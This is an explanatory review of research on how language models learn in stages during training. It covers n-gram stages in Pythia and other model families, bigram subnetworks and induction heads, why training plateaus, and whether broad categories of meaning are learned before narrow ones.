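A language model first converts the 0s and 1s for each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Belrose and colleagues showed that if two sources of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their embeddings still have the same moments up to that order.

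The link matters because a general argument suggests that networks should learn low-order moments first. A network's average loss can be written as a sum with one term for each moment of the data. Each term multiplies the moment by a measure of how strongly the loss responds to it. At the start of training, the terms shrink very quickly as the order rises, so gradient descent can reduce the loss most by learning averages and pairwise correlations. Belrose and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proof, because it assumes that the untrained network responds smoothly to its input.

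### Testing Pythia on artificial text

Belrose and colleagues tested the prediction on the whole Pythia family of transformers, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and have public checkpoints from the first training steps onwards. All the models were trained on the Pile, a text collection of about 300 billion tokens. The researchers used word and word-pair counts from the Pile to generate unigram and bigram texts of about 2,000 tokens each. A bigram text matches the Pile's word-pair frequencies but is otherwise as random as possible. They also generated 3-gram and 4-gram texts, using counts from part of the collection.

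A model that relies only on word frequencies should do about as well on unigram text as any model could. Once it starts to rely on grammar and meaning, it should do worse, because unigram text has neither. Pythia's loss on both unigram and bigram text fell steeply, reached a minimum between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. The minimum always came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. The divergence between Pythia's predictions and those of unigram and bigram models, measured on the same checkpoints, followed a similar pattern.

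Changing the random starting weights made very little difference to the curves in the four model sizes that have several training runs. Belrose and colleagues also retrained the two smaller models with a much longer warm-up, the initial period when the size of each weight change gradually increases. This did not consistently change the shape of the curves, so the early dip is probably not a side effect of the warm-up.

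The evidence is weaker for longer patterns. The loss on 3-gram and 4-gram text never rose again, although the 3-gram loss flattened at about the time the 1-gram and 2-gram losses were rising. The test therefore shows that Pythia relies on single words and pairs for part of training and then stops doing so, but it does not show the same for triples.

After step 1,000 or so, the loss on unigram and bigram text began to fall a second time. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model uses the earlier part of a text to improve its predictions for the rest. For example, after processing many shuffled words, a model can adjust its predictions to fit shuffled text. To check this explanation, they measured the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model at each position in the text. At early checkpoints, the loss was the same at every position, but at later ones it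 fell from the beginning of the text to the end. Some of this improvement was present by step 1,000 for unigram text, and it appeared after step 8,000 for bigram text. The timing fits the explanation, but it is only correlational evidence.

The second fall means that a low loss on unigram text can have two different causes. At step 200, the model predicts unigram text in every context, whereas at step 100,000 it predicts ordinary text by default and adapts when the context is different. A researcher who looked only at the finished model could not tell that its loss on unigram text had risen between those steps.

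*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the loss gradient inside Pythia language models lay along the directions that encode each of 12 kinds of information, including word frequency, parts of speech and types of noun. In the 1-billion-parameter model, most of these measures stayed near zero for the first 32 training steps, but those for unigram (single-word) and bigram (word-pair) probabilities began to rise at step 16. This supports an early role for simple word statistics, but it does not show whether the model learns single-word frequencies before word pairs, because both measures rose together.

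### Interactions between words that are not neighbours

A sentence often depends on words that are far apart. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) therefore ranks patterns by how many words interact, wherever those words are. In a two-word interaction, each of the other words separately makes the missing word more or less likely. In a three-word interaction, two of the other words together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

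Counting such interactions directly is not feasible, so Rende and colleagues trained transformers that can represent interactions only among a limited number of words. Each additional layer raises the limit. Two layers capture interactions among up to 3 words, four layers up to 9, and six layers up to 33. They used these restricted models to rewrite short children's stories word by word, producing "clones" that keep the simpler interactions of the originals and lose the complex ones. They then trained an ordinary BERT-like model on the real stories and tested it on the clones.

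For about the first 6,000 steps, the loss on all the clones was the same. After that the curves separated:

| Highest-order interaction in the clone | When the loss stopped improving |
|---|---|
| 3 words | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 words | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 words | still improving at 100,000 steps |

They found a similar order on Wikipedia text and in a small GPT model trained to predict the next word. The GPT model stopped improving on the simplest clones within 500 steps.

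This extends the order from simple to complex patterns well beyond five words, and to models that see the text on both sides of a gap. But the models were small, with two to four layers, and the steps between 3, 9 and 33 are wide. The clones are rewritten from real stories, and Rende and colleagues cannot rule out that traces of the originals remain. Unlike in the Pythia result, the loss on the simple clones levelled off but did not rise, so it shows that the model finished learning simple patterns early, but not that it ever relied on them too heavily.

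### The same stages in 1,418 model instances

The broadest evidence comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 model instances, where an instance is one checkpoint of one training run:

| Models | Type | Parameters | Runs per size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | 10 up to 410 million, then 1 | the Pile |
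| Open-GPT2 | transformer | 117 and 345 million | 4 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Pythia | transformer | 160 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Mamba | state-space model | 130 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-RWKV | recurrent network | 169 million | 6 | OpenWebText |

Michaelov and colleagues trained the models in the last three rows themselves, using the same text in the same order for all three types. Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads of the usual kind. They compress the preceding text into a running summary, so they help test whether the stages depend on the transformer design.

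The researchers tested the language models on about 78,000 words, each in its own sentence from the web. None of the sentences occurs in either training collection. For each word, they computed the probabilities given by the language model and by 1-gram to 5-gram models, which used Stupid Backoff and counts from the language model's own training text. They then correlated the logarithms of these probabilities at each checkpoint.

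In every type and size of model, the correlation with the unigram model peaked first, followed in order by the correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. The fall was steeper in larger models, while smaller models stayed closer to unigram and bigram predictions through the end of training. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to replace these simpler predictions.

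From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of their own models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even if the models were of different types. Chang and colleagues also found agreement across their five GPT-2 runs. The runs were most alike when they matched the unigram model, drifted apart until they neared the 5-gram stage, and then grew more similar again.

The number of training steps needed to reach each stage varies between models. Larger Pythia models generally needed fewer steps than smaller ones, but the larger of the two Open-GPT2 models needed more. The amount of text seen doesn't determine the timing either. Models trained on OpenWebText generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, even though they saw about 0.5 million tokens per step and Pythia saw about 2 million. Early Pythia checkpoints are spaced by doublings, so they locate a peak only to within a factor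 of about two.

### What the figure of 98% means

Correlations with different n-gram models overlap because a word that is common in general also tends to be common after any particular word. To separate the effects, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a single regression that predicts the language model's log-probability for a word from its unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They measured similarity with fastText, which places words with similar uses close together.

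The regressions show three phases. First, the weight on the unigram probability rises from about zero to a peak, while the weight on the 5-gram probability stays flat or dips slightly below zero. The unigram weight then falls and the 5-gram weight rises. Finally, both stabilize. The weight on similarity in meaning rises early, during the unigram phase, and stays high throughout training.

At the unigram peak, the three quantities together account for between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. Most of the 98% fit comes from word frequency. The figure does not describe finished language models, because the fit drops quickly after the peak, most of all in the largest models. After the first steps, though, it never falls below 50% in any model, which is still striking for three such crude predictors.

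The unigram weight also stays above zero through the end of training, so the models still give common words somewhat more probability than they would based on 5-gram counts alone.

Three checks make the result more credible. The regressions fitted about 39,000 new words almost as well as the original ones. Results barely changed when the n-gram counts came from the Pile for models trained on OpenWebText, and vice versa. Models trained from different random starting weights gave virtually identical curves.

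The regression includes only unigrams and 5-grams, so the order of the 2-, 3- and 4-gram stages rests on the raw correlations, which do not separate one n-gram order from another. Backing off makes the orders even harder to separate, because many 5-gram estimates are really based on shorter n-grams. The comparison stops at n = 5 because longer runs are too rare to count reliably, so this method cannot show whether a 10-gram stage exists. The models predict tokens, but Michaelov and colleagues counted whole words because the models split text into tokens differently from one another. They expect this to have little effect on the overall pattern. They also scored only the word that came next. Chang and Bergen, like Belrose and colleagues, used a stricter test that compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens, but only for short n-grams.

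None of this shows that a network stores n-gram counts. The smallest Pythia model has 14 million parameters, too few to store a count for every five-word sequence in its 300 billion training tokens. Researchers have found parts of Pythia that make bigram predictions, but behavioural evidence alone does not show which mechanism produces each stage.

Michaelov and colleagues consider the stronger claim that any system trained to predict the next word must pass through these stages. The range of designs supports this, and BERT, which fills gaps instead of predicting the next word, also went through the unigram and bigram stages. But the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained for only 4,000 steps, on about 2 billion tokens. The test text was all in English, and languages with freer word order or long compound words might produce a less clear sequence of stages.

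### Larger models

The largest models in these tests have 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Testing larger models requires checkpoints from very early in training, which few developers release. The main alternative to Pythia is OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with up to 32 billion parameters.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tests all four sizes of OLMo-2, at 26 checkpoints each, on comparing two entities, such as which of two countries has the larger area. In the study's controlled experiments, models went through a phase in which they relied on how often each entity appears in text. This phase resembles the unigram stage, but it concerns how models answer questions, not how they predict the next word.

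*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used n-grams to estimate how much the internal representations of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model preserve about the preceding one to four tokens. It found that the model first takes in more information and later discards some of it. This result is about the model's representations, not the order in which its predictions match n-gram models.

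OLMo-2's available checkpoints may also start too late to show the earliest stages. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the first one for the 7-billion-parameter model comes after 1 billion tokens. In Pythia, the loss on unigram and bigram text was lowest after roughly 130 to 540 million tokens. In the GPT-2 models of Chang and colleagues, the match with word frequencies peaked after 33 million. If OLMo-2 learns at a similar pace, it has already passed the unigram stage by that first checkpoint.

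For other large open models, researchers have only the finished weights. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that released versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, as well as Pythia, all encode word frequencies along a single internal direction. In Pythia, this direction is absent at the start of training and forms within a few thousand steps. Its presence in the other families shows that they learned and retained word frequencies, but not when they learned them. Developers of the strongest commercial models release neither weights nor checkpoints, so outsiders cannot run even this test on them. For those models, researchers can only extrapolate the n-gram stages from Pythia, where the stages came in the same order across models that differed more than 800-fold in number of parameters.

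## What changes inside a language model from one stage to the next?

To find out what produces each stage, researchers examine the weights, record which positions each attention head reads from, and remove parts of the network to see what stops working. In small transformers, they have identified the mechanisms behind most of the early stages. A model first predicts from the current token alone, then uses nearby tokens, and then copies patterns from earlier in the same text.

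### From one token straight to the next

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and every layer adds its output to that list. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the total into a score for every possible next token. Because the layers only add to the total, the original embedding also contributes directly to the scores. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this route the direct path in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

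The direct path can use only the current token, because only attention heads move information between positions. A transformer with no layers consists of just this path, so the best it can do is reproduce bigram probabilities. Multiplying its embedding and unembedding matrices gives a score for every pair of tokens, such as a high score for "Obama" after "Barack". In models with more layers, the direct path seems to hold bigram statistics that more general grammatical rules do not cover.

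Elhage and colleagues studied models made only of attention layers. Standard transformers also have MLP layers, which process each position separately and can therefore store bigram statistics too. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the weights that produce bigram predictions in trained Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1 billion parameters. They froze each model and trained a mask that kept some weights and set the others to zero. They trained the mask to keep few weights while making the model predict like a bigram model.

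In all eight models, the masked network's surprisal correlated above 0.95 with a bigram model's. The match stopped improving at about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

The researchers then removed only these weights from the full model, and it produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. The finished models therefore depend on this small set of weights, even though their predictions have moved far beyond bigrams.

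Finding such a subnetwork is weaker evidence than the damage from removing it, because searching for a mask is itself a kind of training. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in untrained models, particularly when they supplied trained embeddings, although the match was worse than in trained models.

They also repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The subnetworks matched bigram frequencies best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had most resembled a bigram model. For subnetworks of 500,000 weights, the correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training. So the model keeps a bigram subnetwork as it moves on to longer patterns, though the bigram information becomes somewhat more spread out. At every checkpoint, the first MLP layer held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer.

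### Reading earlier tokens

At each position, an attention head gives the current and earlier positions weights that sum to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the information at those positions to the current one. An untrained head weights these positions almost equally, so it adds roughly a simple average of the information in the text so far.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a bigram model plus a set of "skip-trigrams". In a skip-trigram, the current token and an earlier one, at any distance, together raise the probability of a particular next token. For example, if the current token is "in" and "Paris" appeared earlier, "France" might become more likely.

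A previous-token head instead puts most of its weight on the position just before the current one. To do this, the model has to learn to use information about position. The head lets the model use the last two tokens together, as a trigram model does, and it is also one of the two parts of the mechanism for copying.

### Two heads that copy a pattern

An induction head predicts that a sequence will continue as it did earlier in the same text. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Take the text "Zorvan Quill met Zorvan", treating each word as one token. The names are invented, so the model has no useful bigram statistics for them.

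| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zorvan | nothing useful |
| 2 | Quill | "the token before me is Zorvan" |
| 3 | met | "the token before me is Quill" |
| 4 | Zorvan | "the token before me is met" |

At position 4, the induction head compares the current token, "Zorvan", with the information that the first head added at each position. It finds a match at position 2, so it puts its attention weight there and copies that token, which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token. Without the first head, the induction head could find the earlier "Zorvan" but not the word that followed it.

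To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although statistics from the training text could not have helped. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it is not a stored table of n-grams.

Whether an n-gram comes from the training text or the current text matters for the order of learning. A model can store a general bigram such as "Barack Obama" in its weights, but it can only pick up an in-context bigram such as "Zorvan Quill" from the current text.

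In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared how quickly transformers learn general bigrams, the character pairs common across all sequences, and an induction head, which predicts a character's successor from what followed it earlier in the same sequence. They generated sequences of characters from the pair frequencies in Shakespeare, but gave a few "trigger" characters a new, randomly chosen successor in every sequence. When the triggers stayed the same across sequences, a two-layer transformer predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy after their first appearance in a sequence, and a one-layer transformer with about 55%. A simplified two-layer model learned the general bigrams quickly and took longer to learn the induction head.

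### Five stages in a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows this sequence in a language model trained on real text. The model had two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. The researchers divided its training into stages using a measure of the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights.

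The measure, called the local learning coefficient, is based on the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small margin of the current loss. It describes how fast this region shrinks as the margin shrinks. If a model has two weights and the loss rises with the square of each, the region is a disc. Cutting the margin to a quarter cuts the disc's area to a quarter, which gives a coefficient of 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the region is a strip. The same cut only halves its area, which gives a coefficient of ½. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights make no difference to the loss, so the coefficient is also a rough measure of the model's effective complexity.

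Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient at successive checkpoints and placed a stage boundary wherever its curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | predictions approached bigram frequencies |
| 900 to 6,500 | the model learned common runs of three and four tokens and began to use position |
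| 6,500 to 8,500 | two first-layer heads began to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | two second-layer heads became induction heads, and predictions improved with more context |
| after 17,000 | the researchers found no significant change |

Most of these boundaries are hard to find in the loss curve because the loss does not fall in separate steps. Some preparation also does not show in the model's behaviour. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the internal representation, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction.

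Their second model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, is a clearer example of a change that the loss doesn't show. Each input sequence contained examples of a linear relationship, and the model had to work out the relationship and apply it to a new number. It first learned to answer zero, the best guess without looking at the examples, and then learned to use them. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, its ordinary loss improved steadily as it got better on typical sequences, even though it got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

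The learning coefficient fell in that period, as it did in the third stage of the language model. By this measure, the networks became simpler while their loss decreased. Theories of stepwise learning in linear networks predict only increases in complexity, and Hoogland and colleagues describe a full explanation as an open problem.

Most of this evidence is correlational. The researchers did test the role of position directly by setting the positional information to zero at each checkpoint, which began to raise the loss in the second stage. But they did not show that changes in the landscape cause the changes in the heads. The stage boundaries were similar in runs with other random starting weights, but other architectures or data could produce different stages.

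### Why training pauses between stages

Plateaus are easier to study when the data contain only one kind of pattern. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences built from two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence had its own random probabilities for which symbol follows which, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

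In the sequence A B A B B A B A, a unigram strategy counts four As and four Bs, so it gives each symbol a probability of about one half of coming next. Because the sequence ends in A, a bigram strategy counts only what followed the earlier As. B followed all three times, so its best estimate for B, allowing for the small sample, is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

The transformers began by giving all symbols the same probability. Their loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram strategy and barely improved for a long time. After that, it dropped quickly again, almost to the level of the bigram strategy, as their predictions moved away from the unigram strategy. When each symbol in a sequence depended on the previous two, the transformers went through four stages and ended with a trigram strategy.

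*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why the loss stalls at these levels. A model that predicts as well as possible from the last symbol alone still makes errors, because the symbol before it also matters. But these errors average to zero over all sequences that end in the same symbol. A small change to the weights can therefore lower the loss only if its effect depends on the earlier symbol, so that it improves the predictions for some sequences without making others worse.

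No single weight has such an effect at this point. To use the earlier symbol, a first-layer head has to fetch it and the second layer has to use what the head fetches. Changing the second layer's use of the head has no effect while the head's output is zero, and changing the head has no effect while the second layer doesn't use its output, so the gradient for each part is zero until the other changes. The same mutual dependence slows learning in a two-layer linear network when its weights are small.

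Varre and colleagues proved that, for n-grams of any length and vocabularies of any size, the shorter n-gram solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero. The gradient reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Noise in training or the curvature of the loss landscape eventually moves the model away from these points, and the loss drops again.

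In one experiment, a model with two first-layer heads learned sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous two. Both heads first spread their attention evenly over all earlier positions. At the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous symbol, and the model behaved like a bigram model. Then the second head shifted its attention to the symbol two places back, and the loss fell to the level of a trigram model.

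This explains why training pauses at a shorter n-gram, but not why it reaches the shorter n-grams in order. Under certain assumptions, the proof also covers a model that uses only the symbol two places back, which in these artificial sequences is on average as informative as the previous symbol.

Edelman and colleagues partly explain the first step, using a simplified model with two symbols. They calculated that the first update makes the first layer favour the current position, with the preference fading over distance. If the second layer has hardly changed yet, the result is the unigram strategy. The first layer starts to favour the previous position only after a second update.

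Ordinary text contains many patterns of different strengths, and their plateaus may overlap. That would fit the fairly smooth loss curve of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, and the continuous decline seen in linear networks when many steps merge. But nobody has proved the near-stationary result for a model trained on natural text.

### Does each stage depend on the one before?

Abilities that appear in a fixed order may not build on one another. Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that unigram counts gave no useful information. The transformers then learned the bigram strategy much faster, without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of data. In this task, the unigram stage appears to delay the bigram strategy rather than help the model learn it.

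*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reaches a similar result for another small task. It describes a transformer by 19 quantities, three of which together form an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in nearly the same way, but slightly earlier, so the other 16 had not helped it to form.

Inside the induction circuit, however, some parts do have to be learned first. Bietti and colleagues froze different weights for the first 300 steps of training. The attention weights learned nothing useful until the model had learned an output matrix, which turns what the second head reads into a prediction. The model could learn this matrix while its attention was still spread evenly, because the right answer always appears somewhere in the earlier text. A model in this state resembles the "bag of words" model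 that Choshen and colleagues found to match GPT-2's predictions early in training.

Bietti and colleagues also found that the second layer's attention was easier to learn before the first layer's than after it. Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token heads appear before induction heads, which seems to contradict this, but the two findings may be compatible because Hoogland and colleagues measured where the heads attended. As Edelman and colleagues point out, a second-layer head with nearly finished weights can still have a very different attention pattern if the first layer is not ready.

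The role of a head can also change during training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers blocked the first-layer heads of a small transformer from contributing directly to the output, but still let them pass information to the second layer. Early in training, this raised the loss. By the end, it lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first-layer heads had stopped predicting the answer themselves.

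### Larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers of different sizes through training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The induction heads formed at the same time, and there was a small bump in the loss.

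Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, but not that its formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture, building the work of the previous-token head into the attention calculation so that an induction head could form within a single layer. The induction heads and in-context learning then appeared at a different time, but still together.

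Olsson and colleagues present evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They consider this evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only moderate for large models, where it consists of correlations that could have another cause.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints each of three models with about a billion active parameters. These were Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. Xu tested every attention head on random sequences that contained a repeated token. Induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, whose first public checkpoint is at that point. In the head that was Pythia's strongest induction head at the final checkpoint, attention to the correct position was about 4 times the baseline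 after 1 billion tokens and 172 times after 6 billion.

The gaps between checkpoints are too wide to show whether previous-token heads formed before induction heads. In Pythia, many previous-token heads and the first few induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes Pythia as the only model family with public checkpoints early enough to study when induction heads form.

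Xu also found that the ability outlasts the heads that first provide it. Of all the heads that were induction heads at the beginning or the end, only about a third were induction heads at both points. In OLMoE, attention in the two strongest early heads fell from about 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. Xu removed groups of heads and found that some heads that had lost the typical attention pattern still mattered, because they had switched to detecting repeated tokens. Looking only at attention patterns can therefore miss part of the circuit.

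Removal experiments also suggest that induction heads explain only part of in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, removing induction heads did less damage to tasks taught by a few examples than removing function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. When the models were tested on ordinary text, however, the increase in loss from removing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens, while the increase from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off. In the two modified models, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens.

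## Do language models learn broad categories of meaning before narrow ones?

The n-gram stages and the circuits behind them concern which earlier tokens a model uses. The original finding about plants, animals and canaries concerned categories of meaning, which a model could learn in any order while passing through every n-gram stage. Small transformers trained on artificial data learn broad categories first when those categories have the strongest support in the data. Studies of larger models seem to show the opposite, though they probably don't measure the same thing.

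### The living things again, in a transformer

In the most direct test, Jones and McClelland trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 92 sentences based on Rumelhart and Todd's facts. Each sentence combines one of eight living things, one of four relations such as "can" or "has", and one of 36 completions. The model has to predict the completion.

The researchers split the loss into two parts. The first rises when the model gives probability to completions that do not fit the relation, such as "fly" after "robin has". The second rises when the model spreads its probability over completions that do fit, including ones that are wrong for the item, such as "gills".

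At the start, the model gives all 36 completions about equal probability, so the loss is about 3.6 per sentence. In the fast early phase, the model relies on the relation alone, and the loss falls to about 2.1. Almost none of this remaining loss comes from completions that do not fit the relation. In the slower second phase, the model also starts to use the living thing, and the loss approaches 1.1, the lowest possible value for these sentences.

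The relation's position helps the model learn it earlier. It is the last word before the completion, so its information can take the direct path from embedding to output, which involves two weight matrices. Information about the living thing has to go through the attention head, which involves four. The patterns that depend on the living thing are also weaker.

Within the second phase, broad distinctions come before narrow ones. Jones and McClelland applied singular value decomposition to a table of living things and completions. These are the six strongest modes:

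| Mode | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|
| 1 | how common each completion is after its relation |
| 2 | plants versus animals |
| 3 | birds versus fish |
| 4 | trees versus flowers |
| 5 | red items versus yellow ones, in three of the four pairs |
| 6 | oak versus pine |

Mode 5 groups the red bird with the red fish and the red flower, so it cuts across the taxonomy, much like the property of being male or female that Saxe and colleagues discuss.

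To track differentiation, the researchers averaged the model's predictions for each group and measured the distance between the averages. The distance grew first between plants and animals, then between trees and flowers, and finally between oak and pine. The growth curve for each distance nearly matched that of the corresponding mode.

The growth equation for linear networks predicts that a stronger mode reaches a higher final value, climbs more steeply and gets halfway sooner. All three predictions held for modes 2 to 8, even though the transformer has nonlinear parts, more weight matrices and a different loss function. Mode 1 behaves differently because it uses the short path and starts above zero. The agreement is in the pattern of the curves and comes from one very small model.

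The transformer also made the temporary errors that the linear theory predicts. Pine is the only plant in the data without leaves. The probability of "leaves" after "pine has" first rose, because the model had learned what plants have in common. It peaked just as mode 6, which separates pine from oak, began to grow, and then fell.

The task leaves out much of what makes language hard. Each sentence names only one living thing, so the attention head never has to choose between words, and it kept dividing its attention about equally between the item and the relation. In a sentence such as "The robin in the tree has wings", the model would have to work out that the robin, not the tree, has wings.

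### Concepts as modes of a next-word table

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) argue that ordinary text implicitly contains a table much like the one of living things and their properties. It has a row for every word and a column for every context, meaning every run of words that precedes another word in the training text. A cell contains 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. Their theory uses this table after subtracting each column's average, and they call the modes of the resulting table concepts.

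For the four living things from earlier, suppose the possible next words are canary, salmon, oak and rose, and the contexts are sentences such as "The living thing that can fly is", one for each of the seven properties. The column for "can fly" contains 1, 0, 0, 0, and subtracting its average gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25. The column for "can grow" contains only 1s, so it becomes all zeros, because a context that every word can follow doesn't distinguish the words. Subtracting the averages therefore removes the mode for what all four share. The remaining singular values are √3 for animals versus plants and 1 for each of the two finer distinctions.

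An earlier proof shows that if a model is free to represent each context in any way and trains for long enough, its representations of words and contexts end up arranged according to the modes of this table, or of one very similar to it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis build on this by showing that, with squared error as the loss, the problem is equivalent to the two-layer linear network, so the model learns the strongest concepts first.

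Language models train on a different loss, cross-entropy, under which the modes influence one another as they grow. Zhao and Thrampoulidis did not solve that case, but in their simulations the modes that end up strongest also start to grow first. They also report two further experiments.

In one experiment, a two-layer transformer learned sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), it could tell contexts that call for an animal from those that call for a plant. Narrower groups, such as things that live in water or reproduce with pollen, became distinct between epochs 40 and 200.

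The other experiment had four classes, two common and two rare. The model began by predicting the most common class for every input. By step 13 it could separate the two common classes, by step 30 it was starting to recognise the rare ones, and by step 55 it had stopped confusing the rare ones with each other. None of the four classes was broader in meaning than the others. Frequency alone made some distinctions stronger, which suggests a model could learn a broad category late if its members rarely appear in the text.

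They also looked for concepts in real text. They took 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six words from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most single modes had no recognisable meaning. But when they grouped words by whether they scored positively or negatively on each of the five to seven strongest modes, clear categories appeared, including past-tense verbs, prepositions, proper names, months and numbers. Adding one mode at a time made the groups narrower, until they separated past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs.

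These groups come from the table, not from a model's checkpoints. They show that the statistics of simple text have a layered structure, but only the theory supports the claim that a model learns the broadest layers first. Most of the groups are also grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the short contexts and small samples. They found richer categories in a finished GPT-2 model, but the order in which a model learned its categories can't be determined from the finished model alone. The theory also assumes that representations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, and practical models have far fewer.

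### A grammar in which broad categories come first

With an artificial grammar, researchers define the categories themselves, so they don't have to decide which categories real text contains. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, every sentence has one word from each of four 40-word categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. N, P and Q are each divided into two halves, and a sentence takes its words for these categories from matching halves. The halves of P and Q are divided into quarters of ten words, and each quarter of P goes with exactly one quarter of Q. A filler word at the start or end of the sentence prevents the model from relying on fixed positions.

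The learning steps given earlier for the three levels come from a single model, but the evidence for their order is stronger. The researchers trained 100 more models, gave them sentences that were not in the training data, and stopped each sentence just before the Q word. At each checkpoint, they added up the probability that a model gave to all 40 Q words, to the 20 in the correct half and to the 10 in the correct quarter. On average, the three totals rose in that order. The order was the same in six versions of the grammar that arranged M, N and P differently, with ten models for each version.

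At step 15,000, one model had learned that a Q word comes next, but not yet which kind. It ranked the 40 Q words above all other words, but it mixed the four quarters together and ranked some words that never follow the given P word in training above words that often do.

The need for longer context cannot explain this delay, because words from a given quarter of P are only ever followed by words from the matching quarter of Q. A model that had only counted word pairs would not make the error. Even within bigram statistics, these models learned which categories follow one another before they learned which words do.

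The link between P and Q doesn't explain the order either. The table of P words and Q words consists of four equal blocks, so the modes that separate halves have the same singular value as the modes that separate quarters. A linear network trained on that table alone would learn both at the same time.

Knowing that the next word is a Q word narrows the choice from about 170 words to 40, which lowers the loss at that position by about 1.45. Knowing the correct half of the Q words lowers it by another 0.69, and so does knowing the correct quarter. But the halves also help the model predict P words from N words, so over a whole sentence they lower the loss by 0.69 twice, while the quarters do so only once. Both the N word and the P word indicate the correct half of Q, but only the P word indicates the correct quarter.

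This count matches the observed order, but the experiments did not test it by varying the strength of the signals. The models were also extremely small, with only four numbers to represent each word, and this limited room may partly explain why the finest categories took longer to learn.

### A grammar in which the lowest level comes first

A different kind of artificial language gives the opposite impression. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) uses a grammar that builds each sentence from the top of a tree down. In one example, the grammar replaces a root symbol with a pair of symbols, each of those with another pair, and each of those with a pair of visible tokens, so every sentence has eight tokens. This resembles splitting a sentence into a subject and a predicate and then splitting those further.

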